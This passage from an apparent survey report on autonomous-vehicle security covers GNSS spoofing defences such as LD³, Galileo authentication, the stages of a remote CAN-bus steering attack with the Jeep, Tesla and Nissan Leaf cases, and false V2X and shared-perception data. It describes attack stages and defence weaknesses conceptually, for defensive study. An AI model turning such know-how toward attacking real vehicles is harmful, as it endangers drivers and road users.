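In simulation, the method detected 97% of the attacks on two test routes, and 96% of its alarms were correct. The second figure would be much lower in normal use, because attacks were common in the test but would be very rare on the road, where even occasional false alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Nagata and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are hard to set for an unknown route. The method is better at detecting sudden errors than gradual ones, because a slow drift barely changes the car's apparent speed or direction, and dead reckoning becomes less accurate the longer the car depends on it.

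Earlier checks for drones and small robots used a different kind of motion model. One of them, SAVIOR, predicts where a vehicle should be from its steering and throttle commands, and raises an alarm if the satellite position differs from that prediction for long enough. Shen and colleagues adapted it to cars for their 2023 study of localisation defences and found that it did only slightly better than random guessing.

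The main problem is that the model's error was larger than the deviation it had to detect. A car's movement depends on tyre grip, air resistance and the slope of the road, and simple models become inaccurate at high speed and in bends. On one winding route, the model's average error was 1.08 metres within a second. SAVIOR could detect attacks meant to push drones around 50 metres off course, but a deviation of less than half a metre can take a car out of a narrow lane. Any threshold low enough to catch the attack would cause many false alarms.

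Shen and colleagues had to reconstruct the steering commands for their main test, which might have put SAVIOR at a disadvantage. They repeated the test on recordings with the original commands and got similar results.

Newer methods look for a growing mismatch between satellite positions and measured motion. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* points out that an attacker could still choose a false path that fits the car's real movements and the road layout. The paper proposes checking whether the manoeuvre implied by the satellite positions matches what the cameras show.

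### Checking position against the lane lines

LD³, a defence by Shen and colleagues, makes a simpler comparison. It uses a camera to measure the car's distance from the centre of its lane, and compares this with the distance implied by the fused position and the map. The map also supplies the lane width, so the camera needs to see only one lane line.

The difference between the two distances is the sideways error in the fused position. If the fused position is half a metre too far left, it differs from the camera measurement by half a metre both before and after the controller steers the car to the right.

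Cameras make brief mistakes, so LD³ keeps a running total, S. With the settings in the study, each new disagreement r (in metres) changes it to

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + |r| − 0.6)

and the alarm sounds when S exceeds 0.1. Disagreements below 0.6 metres never raise the total. A disagreement of 0.65 metres triggers the alarm on the third camera frame in a row, and anything above 0.7 metres triggers it at once.

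This check works only if the lane lines are independent of the fused position. To test that, Shen and colleagues erased the lane markings from LiDAR data. The average error of Apollo's LiDAR matching rose from 6.4 to 6.5 centimetres, so the matching evidently relied on other features.

In a further test, LD³ detected every attack in 562 recordings and raised no false alarms. The recordings were made by applying FusionRipper, the satellite attack that takes over the fusion filter, to four real drives. The drives covered local roads and highways at average speeds of 9.5 to 26.3 metres per second, and some had snow on the road. LD³ also detected every attack without false alarms on a separate 25-kilometre night drive with simulated attacks.

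The perfect scores may overstate performance, because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same four drives. Zero false alarms in 25 kilometres is also statistically compatible with a rate as high as about one every eight kilometres, which would be intolerable for a robotaxi.

The recordings probably also make detection look earlier than it would be in a slow attack. The researchers shifted the estimate to one side and assumed that the car had moved equally far to the other, which doubles the disagreement. In one example, the alarm came at a deviation of 0.36 metres, but it would come at about 0.7 metres if a real car had fully followed a slow drift. That is close to the lane line on a highway and beyond it on the narrowest local roads, but well short of the 1.3 metres that the study used as the attacker's goal on local roads.

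LD³ switches off where there are no lane lines, as at many junctions. Shen and colleagues estimate that it covers 99.2% of attacks, because only 15 of 1,813 simulated attacks reached their goal in such places. The estimate assumes that the attacker can't choose when the filter becomes vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues later linked this vulnerability to turning while changing speed. Cars often do that at junctions, so LD³ could cover a smaller share of attacks timed using the car's motion.

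### Steering during the stop

After raising an alarm, LD³ brakes at up to 4 m/s² and tries to stop in the lane, because pulling over would require an accurate position, which the car no longer has. From 27.3 metres per second, the average speed at detection in the highway tests, stopping takes almost seven seconds and about 93 metres. The car has to keep steering during that time, even though the system has not identified whether the camera or the fused position is wrong.

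LD³ gives less weight to whichever source has recently put the car further from the lane centre. It adds up each source's distances over a short period, giving totals F for the fused position and C for the camera, and computes the uncertainties

fused position: √(F / C)

camera: √(C / F)

It combines these with the sources' own estimates of their uncertainty and feeds the result into a small Kalman filter. If F is four times C, the uncertainties are 2 and 0.5. Without the sources' own estimates, the camera would then get about 80% of the weight. A false source can gain influence only by reporting a smaller deviation, which limits how hard it can make the car steer.

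On the highway recordings, four attacks briefly pushed the car past the lane line during the stop, but it always came to rest inside its lane. If the car braked but kept steering by the fused position, more than three quarters of the attacks on one highway drive still reached their goal of 1.9 metres, so detecting the attack was not enough on fast roads.

Shen and colleagues also ran Apollo in a driving simulator, ten times for each setting. The table gives the largest deviation in each run, averaged over the ten runs.

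| Simulated road | Distance to lane line | No defence | Braking, steering by fused position | LD³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, low speed | 0.83 m | 7.94 m, leaves the road | 1.69 m | 0.47 m |
| Straight, high speed | 0.83 m | 7.93 m, leaves the road | 1.64 m | 0.69 m |
| City, straight | 1.00 m | 1.84 m, hits tree or barrier | 1.02 m, hits kerb | 0.67 m |
| City, curved | 0.75 m | 0.97 m, hits lane divider | 0.90 m, hits lane divider | 0.43 m |

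The researchers then tested LD³ on a full-size test chassis in a car park at 2 and 4 metres per second (about 7 and 14 km/h). With LD³, the vehicle strayed by at most 0.36 metres on average and stopped within 10 centimetres of the lane centre. Without LD³, it strayed by more than two metres before the researchers stopped it by remote control. The vehicle steered by the false position, but its lane lines came from the map and the correct position instead of a camera. The test is therefore good evidence for the stopping method but provides little evidence about lane detection.

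The weighting could also favour the wrong source after a slow attack. If the controller has time to follow the false position, the fused position puts the car in the lane centre, while the camera correctly shows it well to one side. LD³ would then give the camera less weight. The attack in the simulator and on the chassis grew to two metres within ten seconds, so these tests do not show how well the car would stop after a slower one.

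### Attackers who know about LD³

An attacker who knows the thresholds could try to stay just below them. Shen and colleagues calculate that this would allow a deviation of up to 0.7 metres if the camera measured the lane perfectly. Exploiting a typical camera error would raise the limit to between 0.82 and 0.99 metres, depending on the drive. With a very rare error, the limit would reach 1.06 to 1.14 metres on the local roads and 1.23 to 1.29 metres on the highways.

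These deviations are smaller than the goals in the study, but would be enough to cross a lane line. On a 2.7-metre lane with the minimum shoulder, where the pavement ends after about 0.9 metres, the larger deviations would take part of the car off the road. The attacker would need very precise control, so this is better treated as an upper limit than a likely result.

The researchers also considered using the dirty-road patch to attack the camera. LD³ does not steer by the camera in normal driving, so the patch can only trigger an alarm and then interfere with the stop. They calculated that the patch would move the car by an average of 8 centimetres, but it could still make a car stop in traffic unnecessarily.

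### Authenticated satellite signals

LD³ is designed to detect the effects of a false position, whereas authentication is meant to catch false satellite data before the car uses it. Europe's Galileo satellites have offered authentication to civilian users since July 2025 through a free service called OSNMA.

The satellites add short codes to their navigation data and only later release the keys used to compute those codes. A receiver stores the data and its code, waits for the key, and then checks that the code matches the data. A forger would need the key before its release, so the receiver must know the time accurately enough to be sure that the data arrived before then. *OSNMA definition, status and future developments* (Simon, 2026) describes a 30-second cycle for these messages. Successful FusionRipper attacks took about half a minute on average, so a warning could come rather late for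 a moving car.

Many receivers need only a software update to use OSNMA, according to the European Space Agency's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026). In the agency's outdoor tests, receivers with OSNMA could tell real navigation messages from altered ones. The EU has required OSNMA in the tachographs of new trucks and buses since December 2025, but a tachograph records driving hours and does not steer the vehicle.

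OSNMA "does not prevent spoofing or offer protection against jamming", according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). It authenticates only the navigation data, not the arrival times of the signals, so an attacker can still falsify the position by rebroadcasting real signals with a delay. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) shows that OSNMA is also vulnerable to interference with the receiver's clock.

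Jamming can also make authentication fail when nobody is spoofing. Finnish researchers observed this during real jamming in eastern Estonia, according to RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026). A car near a conflict zone that treated every failure as an attack would stop constantly.

A second service will authenticate the arrival times using encrypted signals. Receivers in Norway and the Netherlands computed their first positions with it on 16 September 2026, according to ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026). Validation is due in 2027, before the service becomes operational. The Galileo programme also plans to authenticate GPS navigation data, which matters because many receivers use both systems.

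A driverless car could ignore satellite positions that fail authentication and lose little accuracy on ordinary roads. But it would then depend more on its LiDAR, which attackers can target with a laser.

### Attacking position and lane detection together

LD³ fails if the fused position and the camera are wrong in the same way. The disagreement stays small, so no alarm sounds, and the car leaves its lane while both sources show it near the centre. Shen and colleagues did not test such attacks, and they acknowledge that every defence based on comparing sensors has this limitation.

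They consider a combined attack impractical because the attacker cannot predict where the fusion filter will become vulnerable, and so cannot know where to put a road patch. The false lane would also have to shift in step with the false position, to within about 0.6 metres. This argument is convincing for fixed patches but weaker for displays that respond to the victim's movements, like the screen in the JackZebra study, although that study did not attack localisation.

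Using several checks would make a combined attack harder. Authentication checks the satellite signals, ISD-SLAM checks the LiDAR data, and LD³ checks the sideways position calculated from both. None of these studies tested all three in one car, and each check would add its own false alarms.

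## Steering commands sent through the car's own network

A patch on the road or a false satellite signal misleads a car about where the lane is or where the car is. An intruder on the CAN bus can instead send a steering command directly, so the car may turn towards the edge of the road even when its lane detector and position estimate are accurate. To send such a command, an intruder has to get past several barriers inside the car, and researchers who got past most of them sometimes gained only partial control of the steering.

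### Messages without a verified sender

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, each in charge of something like the brakes, the steering or the door locks. In early designs, separate wires ran between the computers that had to communicate. The German engineering company Bosch released the CAN standard in 1986, partly to replace this wiring. All the computers on a CAN bus share one pair of wires. The standard is now in every vehicle, according to *SoK: Kicking CAN Down the Road* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 150 papers on CAN security.

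A CAN message consists mainly of an identifier and up to 64 bits of data. The identifier gives the message's type, such as wheel speed or steering request, and its priority. If two computers start sending at the same time, the one with the lower-priority message stops and tries again later. Every computer on the bus receives every message and uses the ones it needs.

The original design does not verify who sent a message. Normally only one computer sends messages with a given identifier, but any other computer on the same bus can use that identifier, and the message itself will look genuine.

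CAN's fault handling creates another weakness. A computer whose transmissions fail too often disconnects itself, which stops a broken part from blocking the bus. An intruder who causes these failures on purpose can therefore force a working computer off the bus.

This mattered little while the bus had no link to the outside world. According to Georgia Tech, a US university that has studied the problem with Hyundai, engineers traditionally assumed that an attacker would need physical access to the car. Cars now have Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and a mobile data connection that is often permanently on. Aanjhan Ranganathan, who studied the mobile connections of Tesla cars at Northeastern University (2026), warns that buyers can neither control nor monitor these links.

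### From an outside connection to the steering

An intruder who starts outside the car typically has to get through four stages:

1. **An outside connection.** The intruder needs a flaw in something that accepts data from outside, such as the Bluetooth or mobile link, a phone app, or a wireless device that the owner has plugged into the diagnostic port.
2. **A computer inside the car.** The flaw has to let the intruder run commands on that computer. It is often the infotainment system, which handles music and navigation, or the telematics unit, which sends data about the car to its maker.
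3. **The right part of the network.** Many cars have several CAN buses, joined by a gateway that decides which messages may pass from one to another. The infotainment system may have no direct connection to the bus that carries steering commands.
4. **The steering computer.** It has to accept the command. It may do so only in a certain gear, below a certain speed, or while a function such as automatic parking is active.

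The car also needs a steering motor that software can command, which some older cars lack. The computer that normally sends steering commands keeps sending them during an attack, so the steering computer receives conflicting commands unless the intruder blocks the legitimate ones.

An attacker who breaks in at the first stage is therefore far from controlling the steering. The break-in may still be serious, since it can expose the owner's location or unlock the doors.

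A remote intruder can use only the electronics already in the car. An ordinary CAN chip lets software send complete messages but enforces the rules of the bus on every one, and many defences rely on this restriction. Serag and colleagues found that it is weaker than it looks. On many common chips, researchers have found ways to get round the rules with software alone and alter another computer's message while it is still on the wires. Such changes used to require physical access and special hardware.

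### Three cars that researchers steered

In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a journalist, Andy Greenberg, was driving it on a highway. They got in through Uconnect, the car's entertainment and navigation system, and left the Jeep without power in fast traffic. *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (Schneier, 2015) quotes Greenberg's account of how the researchers later disabled the brakes in an empty lot, and the Jeep slid into a ditch while he pumped the pedal.

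Steering played no part in putting the Jeep in the ditch, the event that made the demonstration famous. At that point Miller and Valasek could turn the wheel only when the Jeep was in reverse and, according to PBS, only below a certain speed. An automatic parking function needs to steer under these conditions, so the steering computer was probably rejecting commands that made no sense for parking. If so, its check still worked after every earlier defence had failed.

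In later tests described in Fierce Electronics' *Car Hackers Take Control of Jeep's Steering and Braking*, Miller and Valasek turned the wheel 90 degrees at 60 mph. In another, they jerked the wheel on a remote road and the Jeep got stuck in a muddy ditch. These tests show what someone already on the car's network could do to the steering, but they are not evidence of a second remote break-in.

With the wheelbase and steering ratio assumed in the earlier calculations, a turn of 90 degrees at that speed would require a sideways acceleration of about 26 m/s². That is nearly nine times the UN limit for automated steering and far more than ordinary tyres can provide, so the car would skid.

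Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million US vehicles to update their software. NHTSA (2015), the US road safety regulator, describes the defect as a radio flaw that could give outsiders access to some of the vehicle's control systems. The company knew of no related injuries, accidents or complaints, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles due to hacking vulnerability*. The company also said a change to the network had blocked this particular attack by 23 July 2015.

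That second measure was important because the software update reached owners slowly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that about 80% of the vehicles had the update in July 2016, a year after the recall, which left roughly 282,000 without it. A year later the share was 98.6%, which is unusually high for a repair that depends on owners.

Tencent Keen Security Lab, whose road stickers misled a Tesla's lane detection, also steered a Model S with a wireless gamepad. Its researchers broke into the Autopilot computer and sent steering commands through it, which worked even when the driver had not switched Autopilot on. A car's driver-assistance computer is a particularly valuable target because it normally sends steering commands, so an intruder who controls it does not have to imitate any other computer.

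The attack depended entirely on that first break-in, and Tesla closed that route years ago, though accounts of the timing differ slightly. Tesla said it had fixed the main vulnerability in a 2017 update and released another update in 2018, both before Tencent Keen Security Lab reported the research. It also said it had never seen a customer affected. The lab says Tesla fixed the remote attack on Autopilot immediately after the lab reported it. The test car ran software version 2018.6.1, which, judging by its number, was released in early 2018, so the 2017 update was probably not enough by itself.

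The most recent of the three cases is also the clearest example of remote steering in a moving car. In 2025, the security company PCAutomotive demonstrated an attack on a Nissan Leaf built in 2020. According to SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025), the researchers entered through the infotainment system's Bluetooth connection, reached the internal network, and set up a mobile data link so they could reconnect from anywhere. They could record conversations in the car, operate the doors, lights and wipers, and turn the steering wheel while the car was moving.

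The researchers did not gain control of the accelerator or the brakes, as Centro's *Hackers Figure Out How To Remote Control Nissan Leaf Over The Internet* (2025) reports, so a driver could still have slowed down. The first step used Bluetooth, so an attacker would have had to start close to the car. The three researchers spent more than a year on the project and combined 11 flaws, according to CyberInsider.

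It is hard to tell from outside how well Nissan has fixed the problem, because the company declined to describe its countermeasures to SecurityWeek. PCAutomotive reported the flaws in August 2023, and Nissan confirmed them the following January. TechSpot's *Hackers show how they can fully control your 2020 Nissan Leaf remotely* points out that the early report gave Nissan time to update the car's software. It rates the attack as not very serious, partly because an intruder who cannot see the road can do little with the steering except cause random harm. Such an intruder would struggle to drive the car to a chosen place, but a single hard turn at speed could be enough to take it off the road.

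All three cases are demonstrations by researchers. In a keynote summarised in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), André Weimerskirch of Block Harbor Cybersecurity says that confirmed security incidents are still mostly vehicle theft and chip tuning, in which people alter an engine's software. Effort is probably part of the reason, since a steering attack can take a year to develop and has no obvious buyer, whereas a thief can sell a stolen car. Weimerskirch also expects that AI may lower the technical and economic barriers for attackers, so future attacks may take less time than the year PCAutomotive needed.

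### Apps and cloud services

The Jeep and the Leaf were both vulnerable through their infotainment systems. Reported flaws have since shifted to systems further from the driving controls. Srijita Basu and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology classified 413 flaws in automotive software made public between January 2022 and September 2024. *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026) reports that external applications, which include phone apps, websites and cloud services, accounted for 36.2% of them, or about 150. Chips and embedded software accounted for 23.5%, and telematics for 14.8%.

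The share of flaws in apps and cloud services had nearly tripled since an earlier study covering 2010 to 2019. About 45% of the 413 flaws were rated high severity, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*.

These figures cover only flaws that people found and published, and outsiders can examine apps much more easily than a steering computer, so a larger share for apps does not mean that the insides of cars have become safer. The figures also do not show that 150 flaws lead to the steering. Basu told Öz that not every flaw can be exploited remotely or gives access to driving controls, and that the study cannot establish what share of cars an attacker could break into. The US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used lists only 17 automotive flaws from the period.

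A weak cloud service is more likely to leak data than to let an attacker move a car. *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot* (gHale, 2026) describes a leak revealed in December 2024, in which the locations of about 800,000 Volkswagen Group electric cars and their owners' contact details had been open to anyone on the internet for months. For steering, the cloud matters mainly as another way to begin the first stage, potentially in many cars at once.

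Basu's team also scanned 20 open-source projects used in automotive software or its development and identified 827 vulnerable libraries (code that developers reuse). A flaw in a popular library can affect several makers' products, so fixing it in one car does not fix it in the others.

### Keeping the steering separate

Basu's main advice to carmakers is to separate the systems that control the vehicle from infotainment and everything else with an outside connection. In practice, the gateway does this. It can pass the vehicle's speed to the navigation screen and block any steering command sent back. TechSpot lists poor filtering between CAN buses as one of the Leaf's weaknesses.

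A gateway is also a computer and can have flaws. A larger problem is that automated driving makes it harder to separate the steering from outside connections, because the computer that steers the car needs software updates and, in many designs, map data. Strict filtering might have stopped the attack on the Leaf, but it would not stop an intruder who already controls the Autopilot computer, because the filter is meant to let that computer's steering commands through.

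### Proving who sent a message

Message authentication adds the check that the original CAN design lacks. The sender uses a secret key shared with the receiver to compute a short code from the message and a counter, then sends the code with the message. The receiver repeats the computation and discards the message if the codes differ. Because the counter changes every time, an intruder cannot record a genuine message and reuse it. Carmakers already use a scheme of this kind in hundreds of millions of systems, so many newer cars authenticate at least some messages.

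AUTOSAR, a partnership that writes software standards for the car industry, suggests a 24-bit code, which leaves 40 of a message's 64 bits for data. Data that needs more than 40 bits has to be split across messages, which adds traffic to the bus.

Even such a short code is hard to guess, because it has 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible values. An intruder who sent 100 random guesses a second would need about 47 hours on average to get one accepted. If the car's steering commands also come 100 times a second, as in openpilot, the accepted command would control the steering for about a hundredth of a second.

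Sharing the keys is harder. Every computer on the bus receives every message, so the simplest arrangement is to give a whole group the same key. But then an intruder who takes over any member can imitate all the others. A separate key for each pair of computers avoids this, but if five computers need the steering angle, the sender has to transmit it five times with five different codes.

Serag and colleagues describe a compromise design in which one central monitor shares a different key with each computer and checks the codes for all of them. If a code is wrong, the monitor interrupts the message before it ends, and the receivers discard it. This reduces the other computers' work but makes the security of the bus depend heavily on the monitor.

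Authentication proves only which computer sent a message. It cannot detect that an intruder controls that computer.

### Detecting an intruder

Intrusion detection systems check the network for unusual messages. Most CAN messages repeat at regular intervals, so extra ones disrupt the timing. A monitor can also learn to identify the sender from the slightly different voltages each computer produces on the wires. Researchers have located a sender to within 10 centimetres by measuring when its signal arrives at each end of the bus.

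These methods are good at catching one computer that imitates another, but voltages change with conditions such as temperature. The monitor therefore has to keep updating its reference values, and a patient intruder could use those updates to introduce false ones. The system also has to act on an alarm quickly. It can destroy the suspicious message, but a false alarm would then destroy a genuine one, possibly a steering or braking command.

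When an intruder sends false commands from the computer authorised to send such commands, the timing and voltages are correct. A monitor then has to check whether the command makes sense for the car at that moment, which requires a good model of the whole vehicle. One system in USENIX's *VehicleSec '25 Technical Sessions* (2025) combines recognition of the sender with rules about how the vehicle may behave, and its developers tested it on a Toyota Prius and in a simulator. But Serag and colleagues consider complete models of this kind an unsolved problem.

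Their survey divides attacks that forge or alter messages and software into ten types, and finds an effective defence for seven. This count is somewhat generous, because a defence could qualify if researchers had analysed it for CAN without testing it on a real bus. Defences are much weaker against attacks that stop messages from getting through. Four types of these attacks work on most CAN systems, and none has an effective defence against the stronger kind of intruder who can get round the rules of the bus. Only 5 of the 107 defence papers dealt mainly with blocked messages, compared with 88 on forgery and tampering.

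An attacker can make a car leave its lane in a bend by blocking steering commands, without sending false ones. Suppose a car is following a bend with a radius of 500 metres at 29 metres per second, and its steering returns to straight ahead when the commands stop. The car no longer has the sideways acceleration of about 1.7 m/s² that the bend requires, so after one second it is 0.84 metres off its path, enough to cross the line on a highway. On a straight road it would drift much more slowly. A supervising driver could take over in either case if the manual steering still worked, but a Level 4 car would need a backup that does not depend on the same bus.

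### Signed software

An intruder who can replace the software in a gateway or steering computer can remove its checks, so carmakers sign their updates. The maker creates a signature with a private key, and the car holds a matching public key that can verify signatures but cannot create them. The car should refuse any software whose signature is missing or wrong. With secure boot, the computer repeats this check every time it starts.

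Signatures protect stored software, but an intruder can often exploit a mistake in a running program without changing the stored copy. The signature check itself can also contain a mistake. CyberInsider reports that the attack on the Leaf included a way round secure boot, and the flaw's catalogue number dates from 2017, about three years before Nissan built the car. Manufacturers also have to get fixes into cars, which can be slow, as the start of the Jeep recall showed. Over-the-air updates are much faster, but they give attackers another connection to examine.

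Other defences watch the program while it runs and stop it if it strays from its normal sequence of steps. According to Serag and colleagues, these often need extra computing power and special hardware, and many have not been tested for CAN.

### Checks in the steering computer

The steering computer can reject dangerous commands, whoever sent them. It can refuse a large steering angle at high speed, limit how quickly the wheel turns, or ignore a parking command when the car is not in reverse. These checks are the most useful defence against an intruder in the driver-assistance computer, where separation and authentication help least.

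Such checks need reliable information. If the steering computer gets the car's speed from a CAN message, an intruder may be able to forge that message too and make a car travelling at 60 mph appear to be parking. Readings from a sensor wired directly to the steering computer would be harder to forge.

Limits on steering commands become less restrictive as cars do more of the driving. A car that steers itself only to park can refuse every steering command at highway speed. A Level 2 car has to accept moderate commands for lane centring, and an intruder can use the same range. A Level 4 car may need to swerve hard to avoid a collision, so its steering computer has to accept hard turns at speed and rely on other evidence to decide whether a turn is legitimate.

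### Flaws in the next version of CAN

Carmakers are preparing to move to CAN XL, a newer version of the standard with faster communication, larger messages and new security features. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) describes an analysis that found seven previously unknown flaws in CAN XL. Its basic rules for sending messages and handling errors also kept every known security weakness of the older versions.

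The researchers confirmed the flaws in commercial CAN XL hardware and demonstrated attacks on a test setup that imitates a car's network. An intruder could intercept and replace messages, take a chosen computer offline, or give different computers different versions of the same information. Sending different versions is worrying for steering, because a monitor could receive a harmless command while the steering computer received another. Several attacks were faster and harder to detect than their equivalents on the original CAN.

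For all of these attacks, the attacker must first control a computer on the car's network. The flaws make the later stages of an attack easier, but not the initial break-in. The tests did not include a complete vehicle, so they do not show how far one would deviate from its course.

Serag and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about newer networks. They traced most of CAN's weaknesses to causes also found in other shared networks, such as the ability of any device on the same wires to listen and interfere. They found most of these causes in CAN XL and in a version of Ethernet for cars, and concluded that replacing CAN would not solve the problem by itself. The two studies share several authors, so they are not fully independent, but the tests on commercial hardware are solid evidence for the specific flaws.

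Few production vehicles use CAN XL yet, so the standard is far easier to change now than it would be once built into the chips of millions of cars. The researchers proposed changes to the rules that would prevent several of the attacks, and also recommended message authentication and intrusion detection. They informed the makers of the devices they tested, and one maker has released a fix.

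## False messages and hostile driving by other vehicles

Some attacks require no access to a car's sensors or internal network. A car with V2X can act on radio messages from other vehicles and the roadside, and those messages can be false. Driverless cars also take advice from remote staff, which gives an intruder another possible way in. Because every automated car reacts to traffic, an attacker can influence one by driving nearby. In experiments, false messages have mostly affected when a car brakes, accelerates or gives way. The clearest cases of cars leaving their lane come from hostile driving.

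### What V2X messages contain

Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, describe three European message types. Cooperative awareness messages give the sender's position, speed and heading. Collective perception messages list objects that the sender's sensors have detected, such as pedestrians. Decentralised environmental notification messages warn of hazards and accidents. North American vehicles use different formats for similar information. Some services send alerts over mobile networks. Common alerts include lane closures, debris and wrong-way drivers, according to ITS America's *Deploying and Leveraging Network V2X for Expanded Use Cases* (2026).

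In the United States, V2X is still at an early stage in 2026. Regulators adopted final rules for the cellular version only in November 2024, according to ITS International's *C-V2X* (2025). Before that, agencies and companies needed temporary waivers. Atlanta became the first US "Day One Deployment District" in September 2025, according to the industry association 5GAA's *C-V2X Technology Reaches U.S. Milestone with the First “Day One Deployment District”* (2025). In *C-V2X continues to drive the automotive transformation*, the association expects mass deployment of the newer 5G version to start between 2026 and 2029. An older forecast, in Microwave Journal's *The Challenges and Opportunities with Implementing V2X*, was that only 16% of vehicles built in North America in 2030 would have V2X. Most of the uses that 5GAA demonstrates are driver warnings, and these cannot steer the car.

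### How a false message could affect steering

A false message can move a car sideways only by changing the path the planner chooses. An invented obstacle might do this if it appeared too close for the car to stop. But the planner would still have correct lane lines or a correct map, so it would normally search for a path around the obstacle that stayed on the road. The swerve could still be dangerous if there were traffic in the next lane.

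A false road layout is a more direct threat. *SECREDAS* (2023), from a European research project on vehicle security, warns that a misbehaving sender could advertise false road works, traffic directions and lane layouts. A car that gave such a message priority over its own map and cameras might follow a lane that does not exist. This could plausibly take the car off the road, but experiments have concentrated on attacks that change a car's speed. In a more typical example from *SECREDAS*, an attacker falsifies her car's coordinates so that it seems very close to another vehicle, which then brakes hard.

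Gaber and colleagues ran one of the broadest tests of false V2X messages. They simulated 1,870 vehicles for an hour and made 374 of them attackers. Another 150 vehicles reacted automatically to the messages they received. The researchers tested 76 kinds of attack in nine separate groups and in one combined run.

False speed and motion data led to the most collisions, 105 compared with 66 in the run without attacks. In one of them, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 metres per second (about 166 km/h). The car behind accelerated from near standstill and hit it two seconds later at about 24 km/h. The other nine attack runs had between six fewer and ten more collisions than the run without attacks. These differences could easily be due to chance, because the researchers ran each case only once.

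The simulation almost certainly overstates the danger to a real car. The researchers switched off the simulator's safe-distance check whenever a car was acting on V2X data, whereas a real car's camera or radar would probably have detected the stationary car. They also switched off message security. Cars reacting to the messages could change only their speed, so the study cannot show whether any of the attacks would make a car swerve, even though 19 of them falsified a vehicle's heading or rate of turn.

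### Vehicles that follow in a platoon

A platoon is a line of vehicles that follow each other closely and exchange data to coordinate their movements. Most research on attacking platoons concerns the gaps between vehicles. In *Assessment of Cyberattack Detection-Isolation Algorithm for CAV Platoons Using SUMO* (2025), for example, an attacker can make speed changes grow as they pass down the line, or make one vehicle fall so far behind that it drops out of the platoon.

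Steering has had less attention, but there is a good reason to share steering data too. Li, Darbha and Zhou (2026), in *Lateral String Stability for Vehicle Platoons*, show that onboard sensors alone cannot guarantee that sideways errors shrink from one vehicle to the next. Suppose that each follower's error is g times that of the vehicle ahead. If the first vehicle's error is e, the error of the nth follower is

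e × gⁿ

With g at 1.15, an error of 30 centimetres grows to about 1.2 metres by the tenth follower, enough to take a car over a highway lane line. With g at 0.9, it shrinks to about 10 centimetres. Li and colleagues achieve this kind of reduction by letting each vehicle learn from data sent by the one in front.

A follower that uses such data steers partly by what another vehicle reports. If the report were false, the follower might correct for an error that did not exist. Li and colleagues did not study attacks, so this remains only a possibility. Limiting how far the shared data can move the car from the lane it detects itself would contain much of the risk.

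Defences that protect the spacing between vehicles are more developed. *Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection* (2024) combines onboard sensor data with shared data to detect false acceleration reports, isolate the attacker and rearrange the platoon. *Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) estimates the false part of each message so that the controller can compensate for it.

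### Invented and hidden vehicles in shared perception

In shared perception, vehicles exchange sensor data so that each can detect objects outside its own view. They can share raw LiDAR points, the intermediate output of a neural network, or a finished list of objects. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) tested attacks on all three in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*. Their attacker controls one of the participating vehicles and changes its data before sending it.

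The tests used 300 simulated scenarios in which the attacker invented a vehicle and 300 in which it hid one, with three to five connected vehicles in each. The attacker had to prepare the false data before seeing what the other vehicles would send in the same frame.

| Data the vehicles share | Invented a vehicle | Hid a vehicle | Attacks detected (invented / hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw LiDAR points | 86.0% | 87.3% | 83.8% / 81.2% |
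| Intermediate network output | 90.0% | 99.3% | 83.4% / 83.6% |
| Finished list of objects | 98.7% | 0.3% | 80.8% / not given |

The success rates for inventing a vehicle are somewhat generous, because any overlap between the false detection and the intended place counted as a success. Hiding a vehicle almost never worked with finished lists, since one accurate report was enough to keep the vehicle visible.

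The researchers also recorded data from three real cars on a test site and replayed the scenes with false data added. In one scene, Baidu's Apollo stopped during a right turn for a vehicle that did not exist. In another, the attack hid an approaching vehicle while Apollo was merging from a parking place, and the software reported a collision. Apollo moved sideways in that scene because it had already planned to merge. The attack kept it from waiting for the other vehicle but did not steer it off its path.

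To detect such attacks, each vehicle shares a simple map that marks areas as free, occupied or unknown. If an object appears where an honest vehicle detects free space, the system raises an alarm. Zhang, Jin and colleagues report an overall detection rate of 91.5% with under 3% false positives, though the rates for individual attacks in the table are closer to 80%. The method needs at least one honest vehicle that can see the area.

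It also has trouble with small changes. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, report that the check ignores conflicts smaller than about 2.7 square metres. An invented car covers about 10 square metres. But if an attacker shifts a real, four-metre-long car sideways by half a metre, the newly occupied strip covers only

4 × 0.5 = 2 square metres

Their attack makes shifts of this size in successive frames, so that the victim's software either predicts that a car in the next lane is about to cut in when it isn't, or fails to predict a real cut-in. In a driving simulator, the false predictions caused unnecessary braking in 9 of 12 cases, and the missed cut-ins raised the risk of a collision in 4 of 10. The researchers do not report that the victim swerved in either version.

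The attack seems much weaker on real recordings. In simulated data, the predicted path of the shifted car came within three metres of the victim in 19% to 50% of cases, depending on the software and the attacker's knowledge. On recordings from real vehicles, it did so in only 7% to 11%.

Older defences detected at most 13% of these attacks. The researchers' own defence closely checks the few objects that could affect the car's next decision. It detected 58% to 84% of attacks in simulated data but only about half in real recordings. These figures are for a 5% false-positive rate, which would be hard to accept in a system that runs at least ten times a second, even though the full design filters out many objects before this check.

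### Why a signed message can still be false

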